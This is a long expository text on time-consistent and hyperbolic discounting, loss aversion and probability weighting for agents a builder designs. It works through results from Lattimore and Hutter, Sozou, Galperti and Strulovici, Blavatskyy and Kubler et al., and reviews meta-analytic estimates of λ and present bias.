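Halevy's theorem is about choices between pairs of dated rewards. Lattimore and Hutter give a condition for agents that act step by step in an environment that may be partly random. Let w_k(t) be the weight that the agent uses on day k for a reward on day t. The builder can give the agent a new list of weights every day. Lattimore and Hutter call the lists time-consistent if, in every environment, each day's list leads to the same plan for the days still to come. They prove that this happens exactly when, for each day k, there is a constant c_k such that

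w_k(t) = c_k · w_0(t) for every t from k onwards

In other words, each later list has to be proportional to the first one.

If the lists of weights are proportional, the agent keeps its plan, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best. To prove the converse, suppose the agent faces a single choice, between one reward on day 30 and another on day 40, with sizes that make it exactly indifferent on day 0. If the ratio between the two weights has changed by day 30, the agent is no longer indifferent, and a tiny change in one reward produces a case where it drops its plan. The ratio between the weights for any two dates must therefore stay the same from one list to the next, so the lists are proportional.

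An agent whose clock restarts, so that w_k(t) = D(t − k), must therefore discount exponentially to keep its plans. Applying the condition to day 1 gives D(t − 1) = c₁ · D(t) for every t, so D falls by the same proportion each day. Strotz had already proved the same result for agents that can act at any moment.

If the clock doesn't restart, the first list can have any shape, as with the agent that kept its Monday weights. On day 30, a hyperbolic agent whose clock started on day 0 and never restarts still gives day 30 a weight of 1/4 and day 40 a weight of 1/5. Multiplying both weights by 4, so that the present has a weight of 1, makes the 100 worth 100 and the 150 worth 120. The agent waits for the 150, as it planned.

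After the same rescaling, its discount function on day 30 is 1/(1 + 0.025t), where t is now the delay from day 30. This is still a hyperbola, but with k reduced from 0.1 to 0.025. In general, k falls to k/(1 + kT) after T days, so the agent becomes more patient over time. On day 0 it would wait at most five days to get 150 instead of 100. On day 990, when k is 0.001, it would wait up to 500 days. On day 30, a copy of the program started on day 0 and another started that day would make opposite choices between 100 now and 150 in ten days. The builder would also have to keep a reboot from resetting the clock.

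Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves a similar result in continuous time and allows tastes to change with age. In one example, an agent deciding at date t gives consumption at date s a weight of t/s. Changing t multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the agent keeps its plans. This agent is the same as the one with k = 0.1 and a single clock, if dates count from ten days before its start. Someone who always values consumption in summer more than in winter can also be time-consistent.

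Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, but a rule like this can fail the test badly. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that counts rewards on the current step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. It can collect only once, and the reward is 1/2 now, 2/3 on the next step, 3/4 on the one after that, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait one more, so it never collects anything. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed final date passes the test, because that date doesn't move. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is rarely serious in games, where rewards seldom grow this way.

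Small inconsistencies are less worrying. Lattimore and Hutter show that when each day's list differs only slightly from the previous day's, the agent's loss, judged by its first list, is at most the sum of these daily differences plus the difference between the first list and the last one that matters. Rounding errors in an agent that discounts exponentially are therefore mostly harmless. Small differences can still add up over a long run, and in the worst case the loss comes close to this limit.

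### Discounting for an unknown risk

A falling discount rate can also come from a belief about risk. A promised reward may disappear before it arrives, as when birds eat the fruit on a bush or a borrower defaults. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. An agent that knows the hazard rate is a constant h expects the reward to survive a delay t with probability e^(−ht). If the agent cares only about expected value, it then discounts exponentially. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* points out that a lender does much the same when it sets an interest rate to cover the risk of default.

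Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asks what happens if the hazard rate is constant but the agent doesn't know it. The agent then has to average the survival curves for all the possible rates, giving each the weight of its probability. Suppose its belief about h has the density (1/k) · e^(−h/k), which makes low rates more likely than high ones and has a mean of k. The average is

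∫ (1/k) · e^(−h/k) · e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all h from zero upwards. This is the hyperbolic discount function. Its rate falls with delay because, if the hazard is high, the reward will probably vanish early. A reward that lasts a long time probably faces a low hazard, so a further delay adds little risk. If the agent's belief follows a gamma distribution, a more flexible family that includes the density above, the average is the generalised hyperbola, and b is the mean hazard rate.

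An agent that discounts for this reason doesn't reverse its plans if it learns from the reward's survival. If the reward is still there after T days, Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's density for h by e^(−hT) and rescales it. The density keeps its form, but its mean becomes k/(1 + kT). With k = 0.1, the expected hazard rate falls from 10% a day on day 0 to 2.5% on day 30. The agent's discount function on day 30 is therefore 1/(1 + 0.025t), the same as for the agent with a single clock. The 150 is worth 120, so the agent waits.

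The same reasoning works for any belief about the hazard. Let S(t) be the probability, as judged on day 0, that the reward survives to day t. If it has survived to day T, the probability that it survives to day t is S(t)/S(T). Dividing by S(T) scales all the weights equally, so they satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition. In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) proves a version of this result for agents that would prefer earlier rewards even without risk. Such an agent keeps its plans if and only if this pure time preference is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk.

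If each promise has its own hazard, this agent also has an advantage over the one with a single clock. It becomes patient only about promises that have already survived for a while, and it treats a new promise on day 30 as it would have on day 0.

Halevy gives a simpler case, in which some promises are good and the rest are empty. If one promise in five is empty, someone offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values the $110 at $88 and takes the $100. If both payments are a month further off, they carry the same risk, so the person prefers the $110. If the $100 turns up when due, the person learns that the promise was good and still waits for the $110. The weights drop by 20% after the present and then stay level, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.8 and γ = 1, but the person never breaks a plan.

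A builder can easily lose this consistency by making the agent start each day with its original belief about the hazard. The agent then behaves exactly like the one whose clock restarts. Averaging over unknown discount rates instead of unknown hazards has the same effect, as Omar Azfar noted. A reward's survival is evidence about the hazard, but not about how much the agent ought to dislike waiting, so the average stays the same from day to day and the agent's plans don't hold.

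Sozou's account can explain why people answer two questions differently in one sitting, but not why they later change their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin make this point in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* with an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they want to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin say Sozou's model predicts that they should become even more determined to do the work on 1 April, because they now think it less likely that the need for it will disappear. This holds only if the two options can vanish separately, since the survival of both is then stronger evidence of safety. If one hazard threatens both, the preference stays equally strong. In the example with 100 and 150, the later reward is worth 20% more on both day 0 and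 day 30 under a shared hazard. With separate hazards, the 150 is worth about 131 on day 30.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is that rewards may arrive early. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush further away, whose fruit is richer but likely to ripen later. At first the blackberries look better, partly because they might ripen ahead of time. As the days pass and neither fruit ripens, the chance of an early meal shrinks. This lowers the value of the blackberries more, because they are the bigger meal, and eventually the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. The switch isn't time-inconsistent, because the bird is responding to new information. The explanation works only if the later reward might come early. If only the raspberries could ripen early, waiting would make them less attractive and the bird would have no reason to switch to them. Animals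 that have evolved an urge to switch may also follow it where rewards are timed differently, and there the switch can be a mistake.

### Does caring about the future make an agent inconsistent?

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that an agent that fully takes account of its own future is bound to change its plans. Suppose you have won a trip to Hawaii in two weeks. If the trip is worth u and you discount exponentially by a factor of γ per week, it adds γ²u to your well-being now and will add γu next week, when you are still at home. If your well-being now doesn't take next week's improvement into account, you treat your future self as someone who never looks ahead, which Galperti and Strulovici consider illogical. If it does, your well-being now is γ times your well-being next week, and you care about the trip only because it will make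 you better off next week, which they also find unsatisfactory.

In one proposed model, an agent's well-being depends on what it consumes now and on its well-being in every later period. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to its well-being in the next period and 0.2 to its well-being in the period after that. In period 1, it plans whether to take 100 in period 2 or wait for 150 in period 3. The 100 is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to it. The 150 adds 0.2 × 150 = 30 through well-being in period 3. It also raises well-being in period 2 by 0.5 × 150 = 75, which adds another 0.5 × 75 = 37.5. The total is 67.5, so the agent plans to wait. In period 2, however, the 150 is worth only 75, so the agent takes the 100.

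Galperti and Strulovici prove that their agent is time-consistent only if it gives no direct weight to its well-being after the next period. They also show that giving direct weight to later well-being can produce present bias. If the weights on well-being are 0.5, 0.2, 0.08 and so on, each 40% of the one before, the resulting weights on rewards are 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and so on, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.56 and γ = 0.9. The theory can also explain why people sometimes want to get a colonoscopy over with, because delaying it gives them more periods in which to dread it.

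The proof assumes time invariance, but the agent's plans don't hold even without that assumption. In the example, suppose that in period 2 the agent gives period 3 any weight w. In period 1, it gives period 2 a weight of 0.5 and period 3 a weight of 0.5w + 0.2. The weight on period 3 relative to period 2 is then w + 0.4, which is always larger than w. This relative weight changes between periods 1 and 2 as long as the agent gives some positive weight to its well-being two periods ahead.

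The claim that exponential discounting is illogical is weaker. An agent can know that it will look forward to a trip next week without counting the anticipation as a further benefit. A builder can treat U as a ranking of plans without claiming that it measures how well off the agent feels. Each reward then counts once, and exponential discounting gives direct weight to every future date. Galperti and Strulovici's conclusion applies to agents that value their future well-being, including the part that comes from looking ahead, but logic doesn't require an agent to choose those values.

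The conclusion also depends on the agent ignoring its past. In period 2, the agent no longer counts the satisfaction that its plan to wait gave it in period 1. Galperti and Strulovici leave past well-being out of their theory. If the agent instead maximised the sum of its well-being over all three periods, including those already over, it would value the 100 at 150 and the 150 at 292.5 in both period 1 and period 2, so it would wait.

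## Combining gains, losses, risk and delay in one formula

The simplest way to build an agent that is both loss-averse and hyperbolic is to multiply its value function by its discount function. Loewenstein and Prelec (1992), in *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, proposed a model of this kind. Their agent picks the plan with the largest

U = Σ v(cₜ) · D(t)

where cₜ is the gain or loss on date t, v is Kahneman and Tversky's value function, and D is the generalised hyperbola from the last section.

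### What the loss weight can't do

Loewenstein and Prelec wanted the formula to reproduce several experimental findings, including that people discount losses more slowly than gains. Someone who is indifferent between receiving $100 now and $220 in a year would typically rather lose $100 now than $220 in a year.

It is tempting to think that λ will take care of this, but it can't. Suppose D is 0.5 for a delay of one year. Under the 1992 value function, $220 is worth about twice as much as $100, so the agent is indifferent between the two gains. For the losses, the ratio is

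v(−220) / v(−100) = (λ · 220^0.88) / (λ · 100^0.88)

and λ cancels. The ratio is still about 2, so the agent is indifferent between the two losses as well, whether λ is 1 or 10.

Instead, the curvature has to differ between gains and losses. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami state the condition in terms of elasticity, the percentage change in value when the outcome changes by one percent. The value function must be more elastic for losses than for gains. For a power function, the elasticity is the exponent. With an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 1 for losses, the agent is indifferent between gaining $100 now and $238 in a year, and between losing $100 now and $200 in a year. The drawback is that the loss weight then depends on the size of the outcome. Losing $1 counts λ times as much as gaining $1, while losing $100 counts about 2.5λ times as much as gaining $100.

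The magnitude effect is another finding: people discount large amounts more slowly than small ones. Someone indifferent between $10 now and $20 in a year might prefer $2,000 in a year to $1,000 now. This requires v(2,000)/v(1,000) to be larger than v(20)/v(10), so the value function has to be more elastic for large amounts, as Loewenstein and Prelec concluded. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami call this conclusion an error and say the function must be less elastic for large amounts, but they derive the same inequality, which supports Loewenstein and Prelec. No power function can produce the magnitude effect, because its elasticity is the same for all amounts. Using the 1992 value function in the formula therefore produces neither this effect nor the previous finding.

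### Spending above and below the reference point

Suppose a consumer has a fixed sum to spend over many years, earns interest on savings, and can commit to a spending plan. The consumer values each year's consumption as a gain or loss from a fixed reference level.

If consumption always stays above that level, the value function is concave, and al-Nowaihi and Dhami show that planned consumption rises when the interest rate exceeds the discount rate and falls when it is lower. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per year and an interest rate of 5%, the discount rate starts at 20% and falls to 5% after 15 years, so the consumer plans to spend less and less for 15 years and more and more after that.

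Below the reference level, diminishing sensitivity makes the value function convex. Each extra dollar spent in a given year reduces the perceived loss by more than the previous dollar did, so the consumer does best to spend everything in one year. Loewenstein and Prelec concluded that this could be any year, but al-Nowaihi and Dhami say it must be the last, because money spent later has earned interest, which shrinks the shortfall, and discounting then shrinks the loss that remains.

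Suppose a consumer with a reference level of 100 a year has 50 to spend over two years. The interest rate is 5%, D(1) = 0.5, and the value function is the 1992 one. Spending everything now leaves a shortfall of 50, which has a value of −70.4. Waiting leaves a shortfall of 47.5 next year, which has a value of −67.2, or −33.6 after discounting. In this example, the consumer waits because the discounted loss is smaller.

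But this calculation leaves out the year in which the consumer spends nothing. The formula adds up every year, and that year has a shortfall of 100, worth −129.5 before discounting. Spending everything now then scores −70.4 − 64.7 = −135.1, waiting scores −129.5 − 33.6 = −163.1, and spending 25 now and saving the rest scores about −150. The consumer should therefore spend everything now. It should wait only if D(1) is above about 0.95, because the extra relief from interest then outweighs the discounting. The result that consumption goes to the last date therefore holds only for a consumer that counts only the shortfall on the date it spends. Loewenstein and Prelec's weaker conclusion still holds, and it is a problem for a builder because a poor agent with this value function chooses to spend nothing in every year except one.

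### Value first or discount first

The formula applies v on each date and then discounts the results, an order I call value-first here. A builder could instead convert the whole plan to a present value and apply v to the total, giving v(Σ cₜ · D(t)), which I call discount-first.

The two orders can disagree about whether a plan is worth having. Let λ be 2, let D(1) be 0.5, and let v be straight on each side of zero. A plan that pays 100 now and costs 120 next year scores

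100 − 0.5 × 2 × 120 = −20

under value-first. Under discount-first, the cost shrinks to 60 before the agent compares it with the gain, so the plan is a net gain of 40 and scores +40. The same thing happens with an investment that costs 50 now and returns 120 next year, which scores −40 under value-first and +10 under discount-first.

Value-first applies λ to every date with a loss, even if gains on other dates outweigh it, while discount-first applies λ only if the plan's discounted total is negative. When nothing is uncertain, a discount-first agent therefore picks the plan with the highest present value, regardless of its loss aversion. The two orders give a plan the same value if it contains only gains or only losses and v is linear over gains and over losses.

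Uncertainty brings loss aversion back under discount-first, though often in a weaker form. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent gains 100 now and loses 100 next year, or the reverse, and D(1) is 0.9. Under value-first, each date has an even chance of a gain or loss of 100, so the plan scores −50 − 45 = −95. Under discount-first, the plan is an even chance of being 10 up or 10 down, so it scores −5. Which order describes people better is an empirical question. People may be sensitive to the order too. Epper and Fehr-Duda, in *Risk in Time*, list an experiment by Ayse Öncüler and Selçuk Onay in which people tolerated more risk when they dealt with the delay before the risk.

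The order also affects whether the agent keeps to its plans. Suppose the agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 per year. It receives 100 now and can take a bet next year that wins 110 or loses 100 with equal chances. Under discount-first, the whole plan has a present value of either 199 or 10, so neither outcome is a loss. The average of 104.5 beats the 100 it would have without the bet, so the agent plans to accept. If it starts a new account a year later, the earlier 100 no longer counts, the bet is worth 55 − 100 = −45, and the agent refuses. The value-first agent values the bet below zero on both dates, so it never plans to accept. Exponential discounting therefore keeps plans consistent for a value-first agent with a fixed reference point and true probabilities, but it isn't enough to do so for a discount-first agent.

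### Splitting a payment in two

Value-first also has a problem. Blavatskyy (2016), in *A Monotone Model of Intertemporal Choice*, points out that an agent with a downward-bending utility function can prefer $1 million today and $1 million tomorrow to $2 million today. Under the 1992 value function, $2 million today is worth only 1.84 times as much as $1 million today. The split payment is worth 1 + D(1) times as much, so the agent prefers it whenever a one-day delay leaves a reward with more than 84% of its value, as it does for almost any sensible agent. Blavatskyy compares this preference to choosing a dominated gamble and conjectures that few people would choose this way.

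The mistake is reversed for losses, where the agent would rather pay a $2 million bill in full today than pay half today and half tomorrow.

Making the value function linear on each side of zero removes both mistakes, but the kink at zero still causes a similar one. Suppose the agent receives 100 today and owes 50, with λ = 2. If it pays today, it counts a net gain of 50. If it pays tomorrow, it counts a gain of 100 today and a loss tomorrow worth almost −100, for a total near zero. It therefore pays today, even though it could wait a day without owing interest.

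How serious Blavatskyy's objection is depends on whether the outcomes are consumption or money. Two dinners today are worse than one today and one tomorrow, and a formula for consumption should reflect that. But $2 million today is no worse than $1 million today and $1 million tomorrow, because the recipient can keep half of it until tomorrow. The objection therefore applies to agents that value payments as they arrive, and most applications of prospect theory treat gains and losses this way.

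Blavatskyy's remedy is to value what each payment adds to a running total. If Sₜ is everything received up to date t, then

U = u(S₀) + Σ γᵗ · [u(Sₜ) − u(Sₜ₋₁)]

where the sum starts at t = 1. The second million now adds only 0.84, so the split payment is worth 1 + 0.84γ, which is always less than 1.84. One way to read the formula is that the agent has a chance γ of surviving each period and cares about the expected utility of the total it has collected by the time it stops. Getting money earlier, or paying it later, can only raise that total.

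Blavatskyy defines the model for payments of zero or more. If a builder applies it to losses anyway, with the kinked v as the utility function, the plan that pays 100 now and costs 120 next year scores 100 + 0.5 × (−40 − 100) = +30. The three formulas therefore give different scores (−20, +40 and +30) with the same λ and the same discounting.

### Present bias from probability weighting

An agent that discounts only because of a known, constant hazard does so exponentially if it uses true probabilities. Probability weighting changes this.

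Suppose a promised payment has a 10% chance of falling through each month, and the agent has no other reason to discount. It can have 100 now or 120 next month. The 120 has an expected value of 108, but the 1992 weighting curve turns a 90% chance into a weight of 0.71, so the agent values it at 85 and takes the 100. If both payments are a year further away, the chances of receiving them are 28% and 25%, with weights of 0.309 and 0.293. The agent then values them at 30.9 and 35.2, so it plans to wait for the 120. If both promises are still good when the year is up, the 100 is certain and the 120 has a 90% chance again, so the agent takes the 100 after all.

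This reversal comes entirely from the certainty effect, the extra sensitivity to drops in probability from certainty that also explained the money managers' choices. In *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020) prove that, for single rewards that can arrive at any moment, an agent that discounts only because of a constant hazard shows the certainty effect if and only if it shows the reversal.

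To prove this, suppose that on the day the smaller reward falls due, the agent is indifferent between that reward for certain and the larger one with some chance μ. On an earlier day, both rewards still have to survive until the due date, which multiplies both chances by the same factor η, giving η and ημ. The certainty effect means precisely that the agent now prefers the larger reward. Conversely, any η between 0 and 1 is the chance of surviving some length of time, so an agent that reverses its preference for every such length must also have the certainty effect.

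Chakraborty and colleagues prove a parallel result for the common ratio effect, in which scaling down the chances of two rewards by the same factor favours the larger reward, even if neither was certain to begin with. This effect corresponds to preference reversals that can happen at any point before the rewards are due, as under hyperbolic discounting. An agent that satisfies independence has no reversals.

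The 1992 weighting curve always produces the certainty effect but not always the common ratio effect. In the example with a 90% monthly survival rate, a reward keeps 71% of its value to the agent over the first month of delay. The share kept per month rises to about 95% after about a year, then falls slightly towards 94% at very long delays. Value therefore drops sharply at first, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting, but the discount rate doesn't decline steadily, as it does in hyperbolic discounting by definition.

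Halevy claimed in 2008 that being most impatient about the present was equivalent to the common ratio effect. Saito, in *Strotz Meets Allais*, showed that one direction of this equivalence was false and proposed replacing the common ratio effect with the certainty effect. Chakraborty and colleagues then found that, for streams of consumption in separate periods, the new equivalence also holds in only one direction if impatience is measured one period at a time. Inferring the certainty effect from someone's impatience requires comparing delays of every length, and even then the inference can fail for isolated probabilities.

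A builder can therefore get present bias from either β or probability weights, but the two can lead to different choices when the immediate reward is risky. Suppose both payments in the example also depend on a coin flip. The 100 now has a 50% chance, which gets a weight of 0.42, and the 120 next month has a 45% chance, which gets a weight of 0.40. The agent values them at 42 and 47, so it waits. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with true probabilities, the coin flip halves both values, so the agent's choice stays the same.

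Experiments favour probability weighting here. Chakraborty and colleagues cite two experiments in which adding risk to immediate rewards nearly eliminated present bias. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide tasks between two weeks and also found far more present bias when the consequence was certain. If an agent regards the future as risky, a builder who gives it both probability weights and β may count the same bias twice.

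Loss aversion plays no part in this. The theorem covers rewards of zero or more, and when the choice involves a single loss, λ multiplies the value of both options equally, so it doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The weights still affect choices about losses, because an uncertain future cost seems smaller than a certain one today, so the agent puts off unpleasant tasks.

### Letting value depend on the date

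Not every reversal comes from the weight on a date. Gerber and Rohde (2013), in *Weighted Temporal Utility*, score a reward x that arrives at time t with probability p as

V(x, p, t) = w(p, t) · v(x, t)

The weight w can combine probability and delay in any way, and the value of the reward can also depend on the date t. For example, the agent might already expect to consume bₜ on that date and care about what the reward adds: v(x, t) = u(bₜ + x) − u(bₜ).

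Suppose u is the square root, the agent doesn't discount at all, and its baseline is 100 this year and 200 in every later year. An extra 100 this year is worth √200 − √100 = 4.14, and an extra 130 next year is worth √330 − √200 = 4.02, so the agent takes the 100 now. If the choice is between 100 next year and 130 the year after, the 100 is worth only √300 − √200 = 3.18, while the 130 is still worth 4.02, so the agent waits. Its preferences violate stationarity, because delaying both options by a year reverses its choice. When next year comes, the agent still prefers to wait, because the value of each payment depends on the calendar year in which it arrives, not on how far away it is.

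Gerber and Rohde show that their formula can produce every combination of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency that Halevy's theorem allows. An agent keeps to its plans if v depends on the date of the reward and the weight falls exponentially with delay. If v depends on the date of the decision, the agent can satisfy stationarity every day and still change its plans, because its tastes have changed.

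They also pick one set of parameters that matches the majority choice in eight problems from earlier experiments. In one problem, most people preferred 100 guilders now to 110 in four weeks. In another, most preferred the 110 when each payment had only a 50% chance. The formula gives values of 2.06 and 1.78 for the first pair, and 0.9369 and 0.9373 for the second. Because the second margin is so thin, the exercise shows only that the formula can fit the pattern, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

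The formula handles one non-negative reward at a time. Extending v to a single loss is easy, but to score a plan with both gains and losses, a builder still has to decide whether to apply v before or after discounting.

### Time consistency, separate tastes and the timing of news

Even without a kink or a hyperbola, combining risk and delay forces a choice. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, examine three properties that a designer might want:

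- The agent keeps its plans as uncertainty resolves.
- Its dislike of risk and its dislike of uneven consumption over time are separate settings.
- It doesn't care when it learns how a gamble turned out, if the news wouldn't change anything it does.

Standard models generally can't combine three properties: separate attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption over time, consistent plans, and indifference to when uncertainty is resolved. Discounted expected utility uses one curve for both attitudes, so changing one changes the other. A model that David Kreps and Evan Porteus published in 1978 allows the two to differ and keeps plans consistent, but the difference makes people prefer to learn outcomes earlier or later. In one well-known financial model of this kind, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki calculated that consumers would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to learn their fate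 early, even though they couldn't act on the information.

A third model, by Larry Selden and Ingmar Stux, has separate settings. Its agent has no preference for early news, but doesn't always stick to its plans. For each future date, the model replaces uncertain consumption with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent would accept instead. It then adds up the discounted utilities of these sure amounts.

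An example shows how the plan can break. A coin flip next year decides what the agent gets. On tails, it gets nothing that year and 100 the year after. On heads, it can choose between 100 that year and 90 the year after. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the agent doesn't discount, doesn't mind uneven consumption, and judges risk by the square root of consumption.

Before the flip, a plan to take the 100 on heads gives an even chance of 100 or nothing in each year. Each year's certainty equivalent is (½ · √100)² = 25, for a total of 50. A plan to wait gives nothing next year and either 90 or 100 the year after, which has a certainty equivalent of about 95, so the agent plans to wait. Once the coin lands on heads, there is no risk left to reduce, so the agent takes the 100 over the 90. It abandons its plan even though it does not discount for delay and the plan already allowed for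 heads. Fahrenwaldt, Jensen and Steffensen, in *Nonrecursive separation of risk and time preferences*, also build a model from certainty equivalents, and they deal with the resulting inconsistency by looking for an equilibrium plan.

Kubler and colleagues show that a Selden–Stux agent that repeatedly divides its wealth between spending and investments keeps its plans when two conditions hold. First, both of its curves are power functions or logarithms, so that an agent with twice the wealth makes the same plan at twice the scale. Second, at any given date, its best portfolio has the same certainty-equivalent return whatever has happened so far. This holds, for example, if one year's market returns don't help predict the next year's. Luck then changes the agent's wealth but not its prospects, so the possible continuations of the plan differ only in scale and the agent has no reason to revise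 it. The coin example failed the second condition because heads and tails led to different opportunities.

With those curves, the condition on returns is necessary as well as sufficient. When it fails, the welfare loss from inconsistency may still be small. Using returns calibrated to market data and a relative risk aversion of 10, Kubler and colleagues estimate it at about 1% for agents moderately willing to shift consumption between dates and about 4% for those who are very willing. They can construct examples with much larger losses, but doubt that these are realistic.

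A loss-averse, hyperbolic agent doesn't meet these conditions, which include exponential discounting and curves with no kink. A kink at a fixed level of consumption would break the scaling, because an agent whose wealth doubled could move from losses to gains.

The trade-off still helps to explain the two orders of operation. A value-first agent with a fixed reference point, true probabilities and exponential discounting is a case of discounted expected utility. It keeps its plans and doesn't care when news arrives, but λ controls both its dislike of risk and its dislike of uneven consumption, which is why it refused a riskless investment. A discount-first agent's attitudes to risk and uneven consumption are separate, since λ affects only the first. It doesn't care when news arrives either, but it is time-inconsistent, as when it backed out of the bet it had planned to take.

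A discount-first agent with exponential discounting and true probabilities can have all three properties if it keeps one account of all its gains and losses from its first day. In each of the standard models, the agent ignores what it has already consumed when it ranks plans. With a lifetime account, the 100 it received would still be counted a year later, so it would take the bet as planned. But its kink would then sit at a fixed point in that account, so it would refuse small favourable bets only near that point, like the agent with a fixed kink in wealth.

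## Setting the parameters from measurements of people

After choosing a formula, a builder still needs values for λ, β and k. Many use λ = 2.25, the median from the 1992 study of 25 students. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) lists several finance papers that use this value in their simulations. Researchers have measured λ hundreds of times since 1992, and most of their estimates are below 2.25.

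### Reading λ off a choice list

To measure λ, an experimenter can offer someone a list of coin flips that all win $20 on heads but lose $8, $10, $12 or $14 on tails. Suppose the person accepts the first two flips and refuses the others. If value is linear on each side of zero and the person uses true probabilities, accepting the $10 risk means λ is at most 20/10 = 2, and refusing the $12 risk means it is at least 20/12, or 1.67. If we assume the person would be indifferent at the midpoint, a loss of $11, then λ = 1.82. Each flip has to combine a gain and a loss, since λ cancels out of any choice between pure losses.

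For someone who is indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble that wins x with probability p and otherwise loses y, Brown and colleagues give the general formula

λ = [w⁺(p) / w⁻(1 − p)] · [u(x) / u(y)]

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses, and u is the value function before λ multiplies the losses. The same answers can therefore produce different values of λ, depending on which weights and value function the experimenter assumes. In the example, λ is 1.82 with linear value and true probabilities, 1.69 with an exponent of 0.88, and 1.57 if the experimenter also applies the 1992 decision weights. If a builder takes λ from one study and the curvature from another, the agent may not choose like the people in either study.

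λ also depends on the currency unit when the power functions for gains and losses have different exponents. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 1 for losses, and λ is 2 when amounts are in dollars. If the same preferences are written in cents, λ is about 0.8, which looks like the opposite of loss aversion. Of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected, 302 use power functions, and 190 of those avoid this problem by assuming the same exponent for gains and losses.

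### What the estimates of λ average to

The published version of *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pools 607 estimates of loss aversion (λ) from 150 articles dating from 1992 to 2017. The mean λ is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. About half the studies used university populations, and most used monetary outcomes.

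This interval is narrow because it describes the mean across papers. Individual papers' averages vary widely. The distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted has a standard deviation of about 0.74, which implies that 95% of these averages fall between roughly 0.9 and 3.8.

A few people with a very high λ can pull up a study's mean. In the 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median of their participants' values, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Someone building an agent that resembles a typical person should use the median, which puts λ nearer 1.7 than 2.

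Two earlier meta-analyses, which Brown and colleagues summarise, found less loss aversion. Neumann and Böckenholt pooled 109 estimates from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Walasek and colleagues fitted one model to the raw data from each of 17 articles on gambles that mixed gains and losses, and got 1.31.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, few features of study design are associated with much higher or lower estimates of λ. But experiments that vary the range of gains and losses on offer find a large effect. In one experiment from *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, 401 online participants judged gambles built from two sets of amounts, $6 to $20 and $18 to $60. λ was much higher for people who saw the wide range of gains and the narrow range of losses than for people who saw the reverse, for whom it was about 1. *Losing my loss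 aversion* reports a median λ of 1.54 for larger amounts and 1.34 for smaller amounts when gains had the wider range, and 0.94 and 0.77 when losses did.

The proposed explanation is that people judge an amount by how it ranks among the others they have seen. *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* gives the example of an even chance of winning or losing $17. If gains run up to $40 and losses only to $20, a $17 gain is near the middle of its range while a $17 loss is one of the worst, so the gamble looks bad. This is a problem for the whole literature, because an experimenter who expects λ to be about 2 has good reason to offer gains up to twice the size of the losses, and that choice alone raises the estimate of λ.

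When gains and losses span equal ranges, loss aversion can disappear at small stakes. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, summarises a 2022 paper by Zeif and Yechiam. They reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion using its original method. But in five studies with 2,001 participants, they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts. In 2025, Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the wider literature and concluded that loss aversion isn't robust.

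That conclusion seems too strong for larger stakes, but the usual participants may not be representative of everyone else. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three representative surveys of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real payments. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles with a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70% to 90% of participants were loss averse.

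### Measuring β, k and the curve underneath

Present bias needs two choice lists. In Halevy's 2015 experiment, one list offered $100 now or an amount between $99 and $110 in a week. The other offered the same amounts in four weeks and five weeks. Suppose someone needs $108 to wait a week from today but only $103 to wait the extra week a month from now. With linear utility and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the first answer means 100 = βγ × 108 and the second means 100 = γ × 103. Dividing one by the other gives

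β = 103/108 ≈ 0.95

and γ is about 0.97 a week. A list that stops at $110 can't measure strong present bias, since it records anyone who would need $150 in the same way as someone who would need $111.

The students' average answers were $103.68 for the immediate list and $104.21 for the later one. By the same calculation β is 1.005, so on average these students had no present bias about money.

Assuming linear utility usually makes people look too impatient. If someone is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year, linear utility implies a discount rate of 21%. If utility is the square root of money, the $121 is only 10% more valuable than the $100, so the rate is 10%. With an exponent of 0.88, the rate is 18%. The estimate of β changes less, from 0.954 to 0.959 in the previous example, because the curvature affects both lists in nearly the same way.

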